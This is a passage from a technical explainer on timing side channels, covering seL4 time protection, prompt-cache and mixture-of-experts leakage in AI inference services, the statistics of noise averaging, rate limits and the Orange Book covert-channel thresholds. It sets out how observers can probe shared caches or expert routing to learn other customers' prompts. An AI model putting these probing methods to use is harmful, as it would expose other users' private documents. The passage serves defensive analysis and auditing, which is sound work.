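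Researchers have since tried to extend the guarantee to timing. *Time Protection* (2018) proposed that the operating system should prevent timing channels just as it prevents programs from reading each other's memory. A proof for seL4's version was still in progress in November 2025, when *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) addressed one part of it.

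Proofs and measurements therefore complement each other. A proof covers every input, but only for the observations in its model. Measuring the system can reveal effects the model leaves out, though only for the inputs tested and within the number of trials run. A measurement that finds nothing is more convincing if the auditor also shows that the test would have detected a known effect, as in the four-request test for resellers.

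### Removing the dependence, separating users or using a schedule

The most reliable way to close a channel is to make what an observer sees the same whatever the secret is, but this often means giving up the efficiency gain that created the channel. Hayes and colleagues confirmed that their attack fails on Mixtral's default design, which sets no limit on how many tokens an expert can process. However, such limits avoid wasted computation and memory, so a provider may be reluctant to remove them.

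Separating users preserves the saving within each user's own work. It protects customers from each other, but not from someone watching the network, and it doesn't protect a provider's model from its customers. It also works only if the system can identify each user, so separate caches failed when resellers sent all their customers' prompts through one account.

On a personal computer, separation can mean turning off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs run on one processor core at the same time. Weiss and colleagues say this would block their attack but can reduce performance by 25% to 35%. They also considered shuffling the lookup table while the model runs. Shuffling would make an attacker's earlier measurements useless, but the attacker could take new ones. In their tests, 250 requests and about six minutes were enough to collect the measurements.

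Releasing results on a schedule lets the server keep most of the saving but makes users wait. Isonomy does this when it delays a cache hit. The schedule must not depend on the secret, and every job must finish before its scheduled release.

The seL4 kernel had a problem with the second condition. It runs isolated groups of programs in a fixed order, each for a fixed period. But a program can request a service from the kernel just before its period ends, and the kernel may finish the request before switching. The next group then starts late and can measure the delay. Murray and colleagues suggest refusing such requests near the end of each period, which would close the channel if the kernel's longest possible running time is known. Programs would lose some of their time as a result.

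### Why noise averages out

Random delays are easier to add than a schedule, but they offer less protection against an observer who can repeat a measurement. Suppose responses are 50 milliseconds faster in case A than in case B. Other delays vary randomly by a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. An observer who averages n independent timings reduces the standard deviation to 200/√n, while the difference remains 50. For a difference d and a standard deviation σ, the best possible advantage is

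advantage = 2Φ(d√n / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x.

| Timings | Standard deviation of the average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 ms | 0.10 |
| 100 | 20 ms | 0.79 |
| 400 | 10 ms | 0.99 |

An observer learns almost nothing from one timing but is nearly certain after 400. To keep the advantage at 0.10 after 400 timings, the provider would have to raise the standard deviation of the delays to 4 seconds. Delays can't be negative, so responses would arrive several seconds later on average.

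With the same numbers, an audit can miss a serious leak. With 400 timings in each group, the expected value of t is only about 3.5, so a test with dudect's threshold of 5 would probably not detect it. The expected value reaches 5 at 800 timings in each group. Yet an observer who already knows the two averages would have an advantage of 0.99 after 400 timings.

Differential privacy also relies on noise, but its privacy budget limits the number of queries, whereas an ordinary service that adds random delays has no such limit.

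Noise can still help when an attack needs precise conditions. Hayes and colleagues found that randomising the order of prompts in a batch stopped their attack, though they don't present this as a guarantee. Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the recorded expert choices with random ones and could still recover tokens, but fewer of them.

### When repetition does not help

The calculation assumes that each timing is a new measurement of the same secret. Someone probing a prompt cache usually gets only one such measurement, because the first probe fills the cache. With the numbers above, if Bob wants to know whether Alice has sent a document, his advantage stays at 0.10 however many more probes he sends.

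Splitting the document doesn't help either. Bob could send the first quarter, then the first half and so on, so that each probe tests a part he hasn't sent yet. If the saving is proportional to length, each part saves only a quarter as much time. Four probes with a difference of 12.5 milliseconds each then give a combined advantage of 0.05, which is worse than sending the whole document once.

Bob can get around this in some situations:

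- **Alice keeps sending the document.** Bob can wait until the cache entry expires and she sends it again. If an entry lasts 30 minutes, 100 measurements take at least 50 hours.
- **Bob has many related documents.** If Alice has sent either all of them or none, each one gives him an independent measurement.
- **The saving is large compared with the jitter.** One probe is then enough, as it was at some providers in the Stanford audit.

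Someone listening to the network doesn't have this problem, because listening changes nothing. If an app sends the same request every morning, the listener can record another response each time.

### Limiting the rate

A provider can also limit how many requests each customer makes. Like output filters, this limit makes a long secret harder to extract but does little to stop someone who only wants to check for a known text.

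Limits also depend on identifying the observer, who may have several accounts, and they don't stop a listener who sends no requests.

### How much leakage to tolerate

After finding a channel, Kemmerer calculates its bandwidth, the number of bits per second it could carry, and decides whether to block it, add noise or ignore it. In his timing example, two programs take turns on a processor, and one sends a message by varying how long its turns last. If switching takes a millisecond and the clock is accurate to a microsecond, the channel can carry up to 6,369 bits per second. Real systems are noisier, so the actual rate would be lower.

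The US Defense Department gave figures for such decisions in its 1985 standard for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* sets three thresholds:

- More than 100 bits per second is high. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as a terminal could print.
- Less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings.
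- If a channel could carry more than 1 bit in 10 seconds, the system should be able to record its use wherever possible.

The main argument for tolerating slow channels is that, according to the guideline, some are deeply embedded in a system's design and closing them can slow it down for everyone. A slow channel is also a poor way to steal a large file. At 1 bit per second, sending a page of 2,000 8-bit characters takes about four and a half hours. In 2013, Murray and colleagues thought that nobody could fully eliminate timing channels on ordinary modern hardware, and that the best approach was to reduce their bandwidth according to each system's risks.

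The argument against this is that harm doesn't depend on the number of bits leaked. A channel carrying 1 bit per second can leak a 128-bit encryption key in about two minutes, and the secret in the clinic example was a single bit. A rate measured for one pair of programs is also a poor guide to the risk for a service with millions of customers, where leaking one bit about each of them could be serious.

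The guideline's safeguards are also harder to apply to an AI service because they rely on an administrator being able to record the use of a channel and respond. A provider can do this when an observer sends probes, but it cannot detect someone recording encrypted packets on a café's Wi-Fi.

For these services, a limit on the observer's advantage is more useful than a limit on bits per second. For example, a provider could decide that nobody who sends up to 1,000 probes should gain an advantage above 0.05 in telling whether another customer has sent a particular document. An auditor can test whether the service meets this limit, although a failed attack would not prove that it does. The limit should also depend on the secret, because an advantage that is harmless for a coding agent's public instructions would be unacceptable for a medical record.
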